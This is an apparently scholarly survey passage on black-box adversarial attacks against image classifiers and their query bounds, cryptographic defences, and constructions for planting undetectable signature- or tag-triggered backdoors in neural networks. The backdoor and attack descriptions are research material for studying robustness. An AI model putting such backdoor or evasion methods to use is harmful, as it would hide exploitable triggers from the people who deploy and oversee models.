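Scores don't help an attacker choose a direction when the margin is flat. But a trained network's scores usually change as the input changes, and most score-based attacks try to estimate the direction of that change. They use a loss, a number computed from the scores that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. The gradient of the loss is a list of d numbers, one per input coordinate, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Someone who has the network's weights can compute it exactly. A black-box attacker has to query the image and a slightly changed copy, then divide the change in loss by the size of the step to get the slope in one direction. Repeating this for every coordinate takes d + 1 queries, or 268,204 for a 299×299 ImageNet picture.

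Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly proposed looking only for the signs of these d numbers. If the budget is in ℓ∞ and the loss is close to linear, the best move changes every coordinate by the full ε, in the direction given by the sign of the gradient there. This is the fast gradient sign method, a standard white-box attack, and it does not depend on the size of each gradient entry.

### How many replies it takes to learn every sign

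The first section gave a lower bound for the case where each reply counts the wrong signs in a guess. Vaishampayan (2012), in *Query Matrices for Retrieving Binary Vectors Based on the Hamming Distance Oracle*, proved it by counting. Each of the 2^d sign patterns must lead to a different sequence of replies, and q replies can form at most (d + 1)^q sequences, so

q ≥ d/log₂(d + 1).

The count is 82 queries for MNIST, 266 for CIFAR-10 and about 14,900 for ImageNet at d = 268,203. Vaishampayan considers only guesses fixed in advance, but the count also applies to an attacker who chooses each guess using the answers to earlier ones.

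The lower bound has the right order of magnitude. Vaishampayan cites a proof that, for large d, some fixed list of about 3.2 times that many guesses always works, but the proof doesn't show how to construct the list. The lists he constructs are longer. One recovers 2,500 signs with about 1,275 guesses, compared with a lower bound of 222.

When an attacker who sees scores moves along a guessed sign pattern, the loss changes by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries where the guess is right, minus the sum where it is wrong. If all the entries are the same size, this change gives only the number of wrong signs. If the sizes differ, it can give much more information. In an extreme case, the attacker knows that the sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Every sign pattern then gives a different total, so a single sufficiently precise reply is enough to recover all the signs. Therefore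 d/log₂(d + 1) is not a lower bound for an attacker who sees scores.

Unequal sizes also make the replies harder to use. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly tried to convert loss values into approximate counts and use them in a search method designed for exact counts. In a toy problem with 80 signs and entries of equal size, the method found all the signs after 22 queries. When the entries had two different sizes, it stopped after 51 queries with four signs wrong.

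The second reason the bound doesn't limit attacks is that they can succeed with most of the signs unknown. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly gave the fast gradient sign method the correct signs for only the 30% of coordinates with the largest gradient entries, and random signs for the rest. The method still fooled networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on about 70% of images. A real attacker doesn't know in advance which coordinates matter most, but the experiment shows how much error an attack can tolerate.

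The counting proof can be adapted to this weaker goal. If 30% of the signs are correct and the rest are random, about 65% are right overall. Suppose any pattern with 65% of the signs right is good enough. A single answer is then acceptable for up to 2^(0.934d) patterns, and the bound falls to 6.6% of its previous value, which is 6 queries for MNIST and about 980 for ImageNet.

### Flipping signs in blocks

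SignHunter, the attack that Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly built on this idea, starts with a guess at all the signs and queries the model on the image with each coordinate shifted by the full perturbation budget in the guessed direction. It then flips every sign and queries again. It keeps the flip if the loss is at least as high as before and reverts it otherwise. It repeats this for the first half of the coordinates, the second half, each quarter, each eighth, and so on down to single coordinates. A complete pass takes about 2d queries. By then the attack has tested every coordinate on its own, so if the loss is close to linear, it has recovered all the signs and does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method.

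Flipping one coordinate at a time would recover every sign in d + 1 queries. Flipping a block can correct many signs at once. For example, suppose all the gradient's entries have the same size, and the first guess is right on the first half of the image and wrong on the second. SignHunter then recovers every sign in three queries.

In tests published in 2019 on networks with no special defence, SignHunter stopped as soon as the network gave any wrong label, or after 10,000 queries. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 on MNIST, it fooled the network on all 1,000 images, using an average of 11 queries (the abstract gives 12). In the same test, the gradient-estimation method of Ilyas and colleagues failed on 63% of images and averaged 235 queries on the rest. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05, SignHunter failed on 2% of images and averaged 579 queries on the rest, compared with the 14,900 needed to learn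 every gradient sign.

An attack that ends after 11 queries is still flipping blocks of 98 pixels, each an eighth of the image, and has not tested any coordinate individually. Every query is also an attempt at an adversarial example, because it uses the full budget. A budget of 0.3 is generous, since it lets the attacker change each pixel by almost a third of the range from black to white.

SignHunter was much less effective against an MNIST network trained to resist attacks. With the same budget and up to 5,000 queries per image, it left the network's accuracy at 91.47%. The best white-box attack at the time only reduced accuracy to 88.56%, so the query limit was not the main obstacle.

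### A bound that includes the margin

The sign bound depends only on d, so it is the same whether the boundary is close to the image or at the edge of the budget. A different argument accounts for the boundary distance r, with ε and r measured in ℓ2. It assumes that the score margin is linear throughout the budget, which makes the boundary flat, and that the direction to the nearest boundary point is uniformly random. This is the hidden-direction problem from the discussion of hidden adversarial regions, except that the attacker sees scores.

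As before, the attacker needs a move of length ε whose cosine with the hidden direction is at least r/ε. Each query reveals the hidden direction's component along the queried direction. Since the margin is linear, a tiny step reveals as much as a large one, so requiring queries to stay within the perturbation budget makes no difference.

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that if an attacker queries q mutually perpendicular directions, its best move is along the projection of the gradient onto their span. The squared cosine of the angle between this move and the gradient is the sum of the squares of the q components of the gradient's unit vector found by the queries. All d squared components add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/d, so the expected squared cosine is q/d.

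Cheng, Wu and Zhu derive this value for randomly chosen directions. An attacker who chooses each direction after seeing the earlier replies does no better, because the replies reveal nothing about where the rest of the hidden direction points. After i replies, that remainder is still uniformly distributed over the d − i dimensions not yet queried. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, a 2026 paper on the limits of optimisation without gradients, proves this by induction. Whichever direction comes next, it captures on average a share 1/(d − i) of the remaining squared length. The average share still missing after q queries is therefore

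(d − 1)/d · (d − 2)/(d − 1) · … · (d − q)/(d − q + 1) = (d − q)/d,

and the share found is again q/d.

Setting q/d equal to the required squared cosine, (r/ε)², gives an estimate of

q ≈ d(r/ε)².

| r/ε | MNIST (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 8 | 376 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 31 | 1,505 |
| 0.5 | 196 | 768 | 37,632 |

Under these assumptions, the estimate also gives a proper lower bound. The final move counts as at most one more queried direction, so by Markov's inequality the attacker succeeds with probability at most (q + 1)/(d(r/ε)²). For ImageNet with r/ε = 0.1, an even chance of success therefore takes at least 752 queries. The actual success probability rises more sharply than this bound, from near 0 at 1,300 queries to near 1 at 1,750, because in high dimension the squared cosine is rarely far from its average.

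The proof relies on each reply describing only one direction out of d. Counting replies could not give this bound, because an exact score can hold any number of bits.

The formula also agrees with the subspace result of Fawzi and colleagues, because their distance of r√(d/m) is within the budget once m reaches d(r/ε)². Their smallest ImageNet subspaces correspond to r/ε = 0.1 and about 1,500 directions. This supports the geometric part of the estimate for real networks, but it doesn't show that 1,500 score replies are enough to find the move, since the slope measured at the image may not point to it.

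### Where the estimate is only heuristic

The first weak point is the assumption that the margin is linear. A trained network's gradient changes as the attacker moves, so the attacker has to replace outdated measurements with new ones. If the margin were exactly linear, all the measurements would describe the same gradient, and it wouldn't matter how the attacker divided its queries between steps. Curvature can also help the attacker, because the boundary may be closer in some direction than the gradient at the image suggests.

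Real replies are not exact either. For ImageNet with r/ε = 0.1, a query at the full budget in a random direction typically changes the margin by only about 2.6% of γ. If γ is 0.5, that is a change of 0.013, which is barely detectable in scores rounded to two decimal places. Smaller steps increase the error from rounding, while larger steps increase the error from curvature. To reduce the error from curvature, many attacks query a step forwards and a step backwards in each direction, which doubles the number of queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) does this in an attack on software that reads text from images. It correctly describes the number of queries per gradient estimate as independent of d, but with the number of directions fixed, the estimate gets less accurate as d grows.

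The assumption of a uniformly random direction probably matters most. SignHunter's results allow a rough check of it. For an ℓ∞ budget, moving every coordinate according to the sign of the estimated gradient gives about the same formula, with r and ε both measured in ℓ∞. An average of 11 queries on MNIST would then put the boundary at about 12% of the budget. The 579 queries on ImageNet would put it at about 5%, or slightly more than half of one brightness level out of 256.

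The formula predicts the effect of a smaller budget much less accurately. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly also ran SignHunter on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Because SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, this limits it to about 0.1 per pixel instead of 0.3. The formula predicts about eight times as many queries, but the average rose almost a hundredfold, to 1,064. Gradients that line up with large blocks of pixels could explain the difference. The first few flips would then gain a lot and later ones much less, whereas a uniformly random direction offers no such large gains at the start.

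### Knowing roughly where the gradient points

If the attacker knows that the gradient lies in a particular subspace of n dimensions, n replaces d in the formula. More often, the subspace contains only part of the gradient. Let ρ be the length of that part divided by the length of the whole gradient. After q queries within the subspace, the expected squared cosine is ρ²q/n, so the attacker needs about

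q ≈ n(r/ε)²/ρ²

queries, provided that ρ is comfortably larger than r/ε. A random subspace saves nothing, because ρ² is then about n/d and the formula returns to d(r/ε)².

Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, looked for subspaces with a larger ρ. They tried low-frequency waves, smooth patterns made by enlarging small images, and the main directions in which other networks' gradients vary. In their ImageNet experiments, a subspace with one sixteenth of the dimensions captured half the gradient's length. With exact score replies, this would cut the estimate for r/ε = 0.1 from 1,505 queries to 376. Their attack uses only labels. With 100 queries per estimate, they put the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients at about 0.02 in the full space and 0.06 in the subspace, although their formula gives only about 0.04 for the subspace.

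An attacker can also build a subspace from ordinary images. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, restricted the changes made by existing attacks to combinations of fewer than 1,000 unlabelled images. The idea came from a proof that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers, the smallest successful change is always a combination of training inputs. In their experiments, the restricted attacks typically needed less than half as many queries and succeeded more often. If the whole gradient lay in such a subspace, the formula would give at least a 150-fold saving in queries on ImageNet. The much smaller saving suggests that most of the gradient lies outside the subspace, although these attacks also use queries less efficiently than the formula assumes.

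A single good guess can be worth even more. Suppose the attacker has a similar network and computes its gradient, and let D be the squared cosine between that gradient and the target's. Cheng, Wu and Zhu show that adding q random directions raises the expected squared cosine to

D + (1 − D)q/(d − 1).

For ImageNet with r/ε = 0.1, a guess whose cosine with the gradient is 0.05 reduces the number of further queries from about 1,505 to about 1,130. If the cosine is 0.1, the attacker needs no measurements, because moving along the guess already crosses the boundary. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.1 is far better than chance, but it is still an angle of 84 degrees. The lower bound therefore offers little protection if the attacker can train even a loosely similar network.

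### When the reply is only a label

Small steps from the image all return the same label, so an attacker who sees only labels must first find the boundary. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes an efficient way to measure slopes after that. The attacker picks a direction from the image and uses binary search to find how far away the boundary is. It then tilts the direction slightly and queries a point at the same distance. A wrong label means the boundary is closer in the tilted direction, and the correct label means it is farther away. One query gives the sign of one slope, whereas finding its size would take another binary search. In the paper's tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, this reduced the number of queries five- to tenfold compared with the leading earlier attacks.

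A sign is worth about 64% of an exact measurement. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, calculate that adding up q perpendicular directions, each with the sign found for it, gives an expected squared cosine of

(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1).

For large q, this is 2/π times the value for exact replies. The estimate therefore grows by a factor of π/2, from 1,505 queries to about 2,360 for ImageNet with r/ε = 0.1. Finding the boundary takes additional queries. The factor of about 1.6 given earlier for flat boundaries and queries far outside the budget is also π/2.

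With label replies, the earlier counting argument for flat boundaries does give a useful lower bound. For ImageNet with r/ε = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 1,091 queries for an even chance of success. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (2026) applies a similar argument to a problem about convex bodies, where finding a random direction even to within 60 degrees takes information proportional to d.

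The query complexity with label replies is therefore between about 1,100 and 2,400 for a flat boundary in a random direction, not counting the queries needed to reach the boundary. Exact scores would lower it to about 1,500, somewhat below the upper figure, so most of the large gap that Ilyas and colleagues found between attacks with scores and attacks with labels must have other causes. Their label-only attack estimated a substitute for each score by querying many noisy copies of the image and recording how often the target label appeared, which takes many queries per direction, while Sign-OPT needs one.

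## Classifiers whose adversarial examples are protected by cryptography

Near the decision boundary of a trained network, an attacker can use either scores or labels to work out which way to change an input. A designer can instead build a classifier whose errors an attacker cannot find without knowing a secret. Cryptographers know how to make such secrets hard to guess, and most of this section needs only two of their tools.

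A digital signature scheme generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The holder of the signing key can compute a short string, called a signature, for any message, and anyone with the verification key can check that the signature fits the message. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker can sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on many messages of its choice. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the keys. Secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. One-way functions are widely believed to exist, but this is unproven.

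An error-correcting code turns a string into a longer one so that a decoder can recover the original even if someone changes a fixed fraction of the bits.

### Signing the inputs

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, start with any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ that an attacker can fool by changing b bits of the input, and build a new task from it. Whoever generates an input x also draws a fresh pair of keys, signs x and discards the signing key. The new input consists of x, the signature and the verification key, which is encoded with an error-correcting code. The label stays the same.

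The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the old classifier's label for x. Otherwise it returns a special symbol for tampering, which does not count as a wrong label.

An attacker who changes only the signature gains nothing, because the label depends on x. An attacker who changes x must forge a new signature under the same key. The attacker could also replace the key with its own and sign any input, but the decoder returns the original key unless the attacker changes more bits than the budget allows. An efficient attacker therefore succeeds with probability at most δ plus a negligible amount. An attacker with unlimited computing power can change b bits of x and try every possible signature until one passes.

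Suppose changing 10 bits fools the old classifier, signatures have 500 bits, and the encoded key has 100,000 bits, of which the code can repair 5%. An attacker with unlimited computation then needs to change at most 510 bits, while an efficient attacker fails even with 5,000 changes.

The efficient attacker fails because it cannot forge a signature, not because it lacks queries. It can make its own keys, sign an altered x and query the result, which lies outside the perturbation budget but returns the old classifier's label. This shows it which alterations would work, but it cannot bring any of them within the budget. The unlimited attacker can forge a signature without any queries, because the check uses only the public key and the attacker can run it on its own computer. The theorem therefore gives no information-theoretic bound on queries.

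The fresh keys also limit the scheme's practical use. A spammer who writes a message from scratch can sign it like anyone else, so the scheme protects only inputs made by someone other than the attacker. And an attacker who wants to cause disruption can flip one bit of x and have the input rejected.

Some classifiers, such as one that reads traffic signs, must always return a label, so Garg and colleagues give a second construction without rejection. Each input carries an encoded message, an encoded key and n copies of a short string. The label is 1 if the string is a valid signature on the message and 0 otherwise. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. An attacker would have to spoil all n copies to turn a 1 into a 0, which exceeds its budget, but needs only one forged signature to turn a 0 into a 1. The adversarial risk is therefore one half, but efficient attackers almost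 never succeed.

This gap depends on a poor choice of classifier. A classifier that followed the majority of the copies would resist even attackers with unlimited computing power at the same budget, since they would have to alter about half of the copies. Garg and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a fragile classifier does not rule out a robust one for the same task.

They respond by applying the first construction to a task for which robust classifiers are hard to learn. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) had built such a task in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. A very robust classifier exists for it, but under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn one. With the signatures added, there is a classifier that withstands efficient attackers, but every efficient learner still produces one that attackers with unlimited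 computing power can fool almost every time.

### From the gap back to hard problems

Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose a learning algorithm produces classifiers with adversarial risk η, but efficient attackers succeed only with a noticeably smaller probability p. If an efficient program can generate labelled inputs, then some problems in NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check) are hard on average, not just in the worst case.

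To prove it, they train a classifier, draw an input and write a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples for that input. They can write the formula because checking a candidate is quick. The formula has a solution with probability at least η, and an efficient algorithm finds one with probability at most p.

With η = 0.5 and p = 0.01, about 500 formulas in a batch of 1,000 have solutions. A puzzle that requires solutions to 255 of the 1,000, a fraction halfway between p and η, almost always has an answer. Standard results on repeating puzzles then give a version that efficient algorithms almost never solve.

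So if every problem in NP were easy on average, this kind of protection would be impossible. Garg and colleagues leave open whether the gap also yields one-way functions, which most of cryptography needs. Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan (2019) come closer to such a result in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, but for limits on the learner instead of the attacker. For some of their tasks, either an efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier or the task yields new cryptographic tools.

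### Errors that only the key holder can reach

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, use signatures to add errors to a classifier. They imagine a malicious trainer who wants a backdoor, which is the ability to change the classifier's answer on any input.

The trainer builds a new classifier from any existing one by setting aside a few bits of the input. One of these bits names a target label and the others hold a signature. If the signature is valid for the rest of the input together with the target label, the new classifier returns the target label. Otherwise it returns the old classifier's label. With n-bit signatures, the key holder can give any input any label by changing at most n + 1 bits.

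In an image, these could be the lowest bits of the colour values, where *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) puts a simple password. A 512-bit signature in a CIFAR-10 image would change at most 513 of the 3,072 values, each by one brightness level out of 256, for a total ℓ2 change of at most 0.09.

Every input therefore has a misclassified input very close to it. Without the signing key, however, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the new classifier differs from the old one, even given the new classifier's complete description. Any such input contains a valid signature, so finding one would mean forging a signature.

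Adversarial examples can still be easy to find, because the old classifier may have many of its own. If it is an ordinary image network, an attacker can ignore the signature and run SignHunter about as successfully as before.

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore state their guarantee by comparing two attackers. One has only the classifier, while the other can also ask the key holder to alter as many inputs as it likes. This help raises the chance of producing a new adversarial example by at most a negligible amount. In the proof, the attacker without help replaces the classifier's verification key with one of its own. It can then sign every request itself, and so simulate anything the other attacker could learn from the key holder.

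The comparison becomes an absolute guarantee if the old classifier has no adversarial examples within the budget. Every input then has an adversarial example in the new classifier, but no efficient attacker can find one without the key. The guarantee adds nothing if the old classifier is a network that 11 queries can fool.

### A secret tag

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a backdoor that needs no cryptography. It divides the input coordinates into groups and records, for each group, whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. These bits form the input's tag, and the classifier changes its answer when the tag equals a secret random string. Changing the sign of at most one coordinate per group is enough to give an input any desired tag.

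This leads to a query bound that rests on no unproven assumption. Suppose the tag has k bits and the budget lets the attacker choose it freely. Within the budget, the classifier is wrong only on inputs that carry the secret tag. The attacker sees labels and knows everything except the secret. Each query tests one tag, and every wrong tag gets the correct label, so by the earlier argument for identical misses, q queries succeed with probability at most

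(q + 1)/2^k.

For k = 20 there are 1,048,576 tags. An attacker who sends a thousand queries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, and needs 524,287 for an even chance. At the earlier price of $2.40 per thousand queries, those cost about $1,260, so a 20-bit tag would slow down a determined attacker but not stop them. For k = 128, an even chance takes about 1.7 × 10^38 queries. An attacker who sent a billion queries a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10^22 chance of succeeding.

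Like other bounds of this kind, this one can fail if the classifier returns scores. If the score margin shrank a little for each correct bit, the attacker could flip one bit at a time and learn a 128-bit tag in 129 queries. One success also lets the attacker attack every other input, because all inputs share the same secret. Giving each input its own random tag would prevent this, but the table of tags would be far too large to store. Generating random-looking tags from a short formula would again require a cryptographic assumption.

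The tag is secure even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, because the attacker can learn about it only from the replies. Anyone who can read the weights can look up the tag, a weakness Kalavasis and colleagues point out in their password. In the signature construction, the weights contain the verification key but not the signing key, so reading them does not help an efficient attacker. An attacker with unlimited computing power can still use the verification key to find a valid signature by trial and error.

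| Attacker | Secret tag of k bits | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Sees labels only, unlimited computing | About 2^(k−1) queries for an even chance | Very many queries, if the verification key is hidden too |
| Reads the weights, efficient | No queries needed | Cannot succeed, if the scheme is secure |
| Reads the weights, unlimited computing | No queries needed | No queries needed |

The last row holds for every classifier, because an attacker with a full description can compute every reply itself. The published constructions are meant to resist such an attacker, so they have to assume its computing power is limited, and they need a cryptographic assumption. The tag needs no such assumption, but it stops protecting the classifier if the weights leak.

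Kalavasis and colleagues try to hide a backdoor from people who have the network's weights. They obfuscate the whole network, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function but its code is very hard to understand. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

Garg and colleagues' proof of the converse works only if the attacker can read the classifier, because the formula it constructs contains the classifier's full description, including the tag. But their default attacker can only send queries. Against that attacker, a long tag creates a large gap between the adversarial examples that exist and those an efficient attacker can find, without any assumption. If the converse covered this case, it would prove that NP contains hard problems and so settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

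### Hiding a secret and hiding its effects

Much of the later work on backdoors is about whether anyone can detect them. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) edit the weights of trained image networks. On CIFAR-10, their trigger produces the chosen label more than 93% of the time. They prove that if the statistical problem sparse PCA is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient test can reliably tell the edited network from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights.

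A proof of this kind rules out any efficient search that finds adversarial examples noticeably more often on the edited network than on the clean one, because running that search would detect the backdoor. But a search may still succeed easily on both, as it does on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) criticises the 2022 paper on these grounds. In another of the 2022 paper's constructions, which hides the backdoor even from someone who reads the weights, an efficient attacker without the key can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

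Their own paper does prove, separately from the backdoor's undetectability, that no efficient algorithm can find the inputs in question without the secret, even given all the network's weights. The proof relies on standard assumptions about lattice problems, which also underlie much of modern cryptography. However, these inputs are collisions, pairs of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, rather than adversarial examples in the usual sense.

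The first layer of the network multiplies the d input coordinates, which must be whole numbers, by a matrix of random Gaussian entries to get m numbers, where m is much smaller than d. Training never changes this matrix. The trainer picks a random vector z with d entries, each +1 or −1, and draws each row of the matrix so that its product with z is almost zero. Adding z to any input therefore leaves the output almost unchanged.

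The theorem requires that the later layers not stretch or shrink distances too much. Any collision in the full network must then already be a collision in the first layer, and finding it there would solve a problem that is hard under the lattice assumptions. The limit on distances generally excludes classifiers, which reduce their input to a few class scores. The theorem is better suited to networks that output an embedding, a longer list of numbers that describes the image.

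The method also needs d/m to be large, because the trainer's advantage over everyone else is of order 2^(d/m) divided by at least √(dm). Bogdanov and colleagues tried it on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with d = 784 and m = 256. With these values, 2^(d/m) is about 8 and √(dm) is 448, so if the hidden constants are moderate, the theorem guarantees no advantage.

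Tests on a single layer suggest that the true advantage is much larger than the theorem guarantees. With d = 100 and m = 30, the planted z gave an output of length 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Three algorithms that searched without the secret got no lower than 0.13.

### Could ordinary training produce such protection?

Training is very unlikely to produce a signature check on its own. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes the check as a separate circuit that runs beside the classifier and needs no fine-tuning, so the designer attaches it without any training.

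Training would also be unlikely to produce such a scheme, because in the first task of Garg and colleagues, a classifier that ignores the signatures is exactly as accurate on unaltered inputs as one that checks them. Bogdanov and colleagues also observe that small changes to the implementation of a cryptographic scheme can destroy its security, and that most schemes rely on exact arithmetic that neural networks cannot easily express.

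The random first layer is a partial exception. Collisions are also hard to find in honestly trained networks of the same design, because the hardness comes from the random matrix, not the backdoor. A standard component of machine learning can therefore have unintended cryptographic properties. But the proof requires this layer to stay frozen, while ordinary training adjusts it. Hard-to-find collisions also don't make it harder to find a misclassified image close to a given one.

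Garg and colleagues leave open whether image classifiers can be protected this way. Such protection is impossible for some simpler inputs, because polynomial-time attacks always exist when the coordinates are independent and the budget counts changed coordinates. Garg and colleagues also suggest that some networks trained to resist attacks may be safer than their certificates show, since certificates assume an attacker who can find every adversarial example.

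Marro and Lombardi's measurements give little support to that hope. Efficient attacks on small trained networks did not greatly overestimate the distance to the boundary, as they would have if the networks had many adversarial examples that those attacks could not find. For large networks, the exact distance usually takes too much computation to find, so a larger overestimate could go unnoticed.

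## Distributions for which few queries always suffice

The secret tag and the signature scheme are hard to attack because errors are extremely rare or because the inputs have a special structure. Without these properties, there are settings where every classifier is easy to attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) proved this in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* for inputs with d independent coordinates, when the budget limits how many coordinates change. If a classifier gets a constant fraction of such inputs wrong, an attacker can find an adversarial example for almost every input by changing on the order of √d coordinates, using a number of queries polynomial in d. This holds for any task, classifier or training method.

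### Why an error is never far away

Suppose each input consists of 784 fair coin flips, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and the classifier is wrong whenever at most 392 of them are heads. It is then wrong on slightly more than half of all inputs. The number of heads has a standard deviation of √784/2 = 14, so only about 2% of inputs have more than 420 heads. The other 98% are at most √784 = 28 flips from a misclassified input.

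A rarer error region is not much farther away. If the classifier errs only on inputs with at most 359 heads, its error rate is about 1%, and 99% of inputs are within 65 flips of an error. Error regions defined by counting heads are the worst case for the attacker, because any other region of the same probability is at least as close to most inputs.

Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and it holds for any independent coordinates, not just coin flips. If the error region has probability δ, all but a fraction κ of inputs can be moved into it by changing at most a constant times √(d · ln(1/(δκ))) coordinates. Earlier work used this to show that adversarial examples exist, but not how to find them.

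Random changes rarely produce an error. Suppose an input in the first example has 406 heads and needs 14 fewer to become an error. Turning over 28 randomly chosen coins achieves this about one time in 100. With 150,528 coins, the dimension of an ImageNet picture, a typical input needs 194 fewer heads, and turning over 388 randomly chosen coins achieves this less than one time in 10^22.

### Tracking the chance of an error

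The attack fixes the coordinates one at a time, in order. It keeps track of V, the probability that the input will end up in the error region if the fixed coordinates stay the same and the rest are redrawn at random. V starts at the error rate δ and ends at either 0 or 1, because by then there are no coordinates left to redraw.

Suppose there are only three coins, and the classifier is wrong when at least two show tails. V starts at 1/2. Settling the first coin as heads lowers V to 1/4, and settling it as tails raises V to 3/4.

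In the version by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, the attacker picks a threshold of roughly δ/√d. It sets the current coordinate to the best value it can find if some value would raise V by at least the threshold, or if the existing value would lower V by at least the threshold. Otherwise it leaves the coordinate unchanged.

The coordinates left alone each move V by less than the threshold, and on average they do not lower it. Their ups and downs mostly cancel, so over d coordinates they are unlikely to lower V by much more than √d times the threshold. With the threshold set slightly below δ/√d, V therefore almost never falls to zero, and the input ends up as an error. Each altered coordinate, meanwhile, gains at least about the threshold compared with the alternative. Since V cannot exceed 1, there is only room for about √d/δ alterations. To succeed on all but a fraction κ of inputs, the attack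 changes on average at most

(2/δ) · √(d · ln(2/κ))

coordinates.

The factor 1/δ makes this bound weak. For a 99% success rate, the bound is below d only if the classifier gets more than 16% of inputs wrong at d = 784, or more than 8% at d = 3,072. Below those error rates, the bound allows the attacker to replace the whole input.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) removed this weakness by measuring changes in V relative to its current value. For d = 784 and δ = 1%, the attacker alters a coordinate if doing so would raise V by at least 11%, or if keeping its existing value would lower V by at least 10%. With these proportional thresholds, a small V cannot drop straight to zero, as it could with a fixed threshold.

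The number of alterations can be bounded using the natural logarithm of V, which has to rise by 4.6 for V to go from 1% to certainty. Coordinates left alone lower the logarithm slightly on average, because a 10% fall in V lowers it by more than a 10% rise raises it. This loss averages at most 0.006 per coordinate, or 4.6 in total, so alterations have to contribute at most 9.2. Each one contributes at least 0.108, either by raising the logarithm or by preventing a fall, so there are at most 85 alterations on average. The general bound is √(2d · ln(1/δ)), plus a negligible amount for errors in estimating V.

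| Error rate δ | d = 784 | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 | 65 | 457 |
| 10% | 60 | 119 | 833 |
| 1% | 85 | 168 | 1,177 |
| One in a million | 147 | 291 | 2,039 |

The entries are upper bounds on the average number of changed coordinates. Etesami and colleagues also bound the number of changes for nearly every input, and this bound matches the limit set by concentration of measure up to a constant factor. It holds for error rates as low as one over any polynomial in d, and the attack uses a polynomial number of queries.

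### What the attacker has to ask

To estimate V, the attacker keeps the settled coordinates, draws the rest at random, sends the result to the classifier and checks whether the label is wrong. It repeats this many times and uses the fraction of wrong labels as its estimate. The classifier only needs to return labels, but the attacker must be able to draw fresh inputs from the distribution and must know the true label of every input it makes up.

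Most of these queries are far from the input under attack. With 784 coins, the first queries differ from it in about 392 places, although the final change may be only a few dozen flips. Etesami and colleagues prove that the attacker needs such distant queries. They first show that, as in the earlier problem of the hidden direction, an attacker who queries only points within the budget gains nothing from adapting its queries to the replies. They then show that no fixed list of queries of polynomial length works against a flat boundary with a random orientation, even with a budget well above √d.

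The number of queries is polynomial but can be very large. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody give a running time on the order of d^12/(δκ)^5 times the number of bits per coordinate. With the settings in their proof, attacking a single input with d = 784, δ = 50% and κ = 1% would take about 2 × 10^24 queries.

Much of that comes from wasteful steps in the proof. Detecting a proportional change of λ in a probability δ takes about 1/(λ²δ) samples. The proportional attack uses a λ of about 1/√d, ignoring logarithms, so each coordinate needs about d/δ samples and the whole attack needs about d²/δ. For d = 784 and δ = 1%, that is roughly 60 million queries per input. This rough estimate is unproven and assumes that each coordinate has only a few possible values.

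### How the hardness results survive

The secret-tag example from the previous section shows that the number of queries has to grow with 1/δ. Suppose the coordinates are independent, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the classifier errs only on inputs that carry a secret 20-bit tag. All the assumptions of the attack hold, and the error rate δ is about one in a million, but the attacker still needs about 1/(2δ) queries for an even chance of success. With a 128-bit tag, making a number of queries polynomial in 1/δ is infeasible. The pockets and dips hidden near a single image likewise occupy an exponentially small share of all inputs.

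The accuracy theorem of Głuch and Urbanke also concerns low error rates, but its lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. At δ = 10⁻²⁰ the bound is about 64 queries, while the attack described here needs more than 10²⁰, so the results are compatible but far apart. The goals also differ, since the attack here makes new queries for every input.

The independence assumption fails for the signature-protected classifier. The signature depends on the rest of the input, and the bits of the encoded key depend on one another. Because the code can repair 5,000 changes, any two inputs with different keys differ in at least 10,001 places. About half of all inputs have a key that begins with 0, and every other input is at least 10,001 changes away from that half. If the bits were independent, most inputs would be within a few hundred changes of it.

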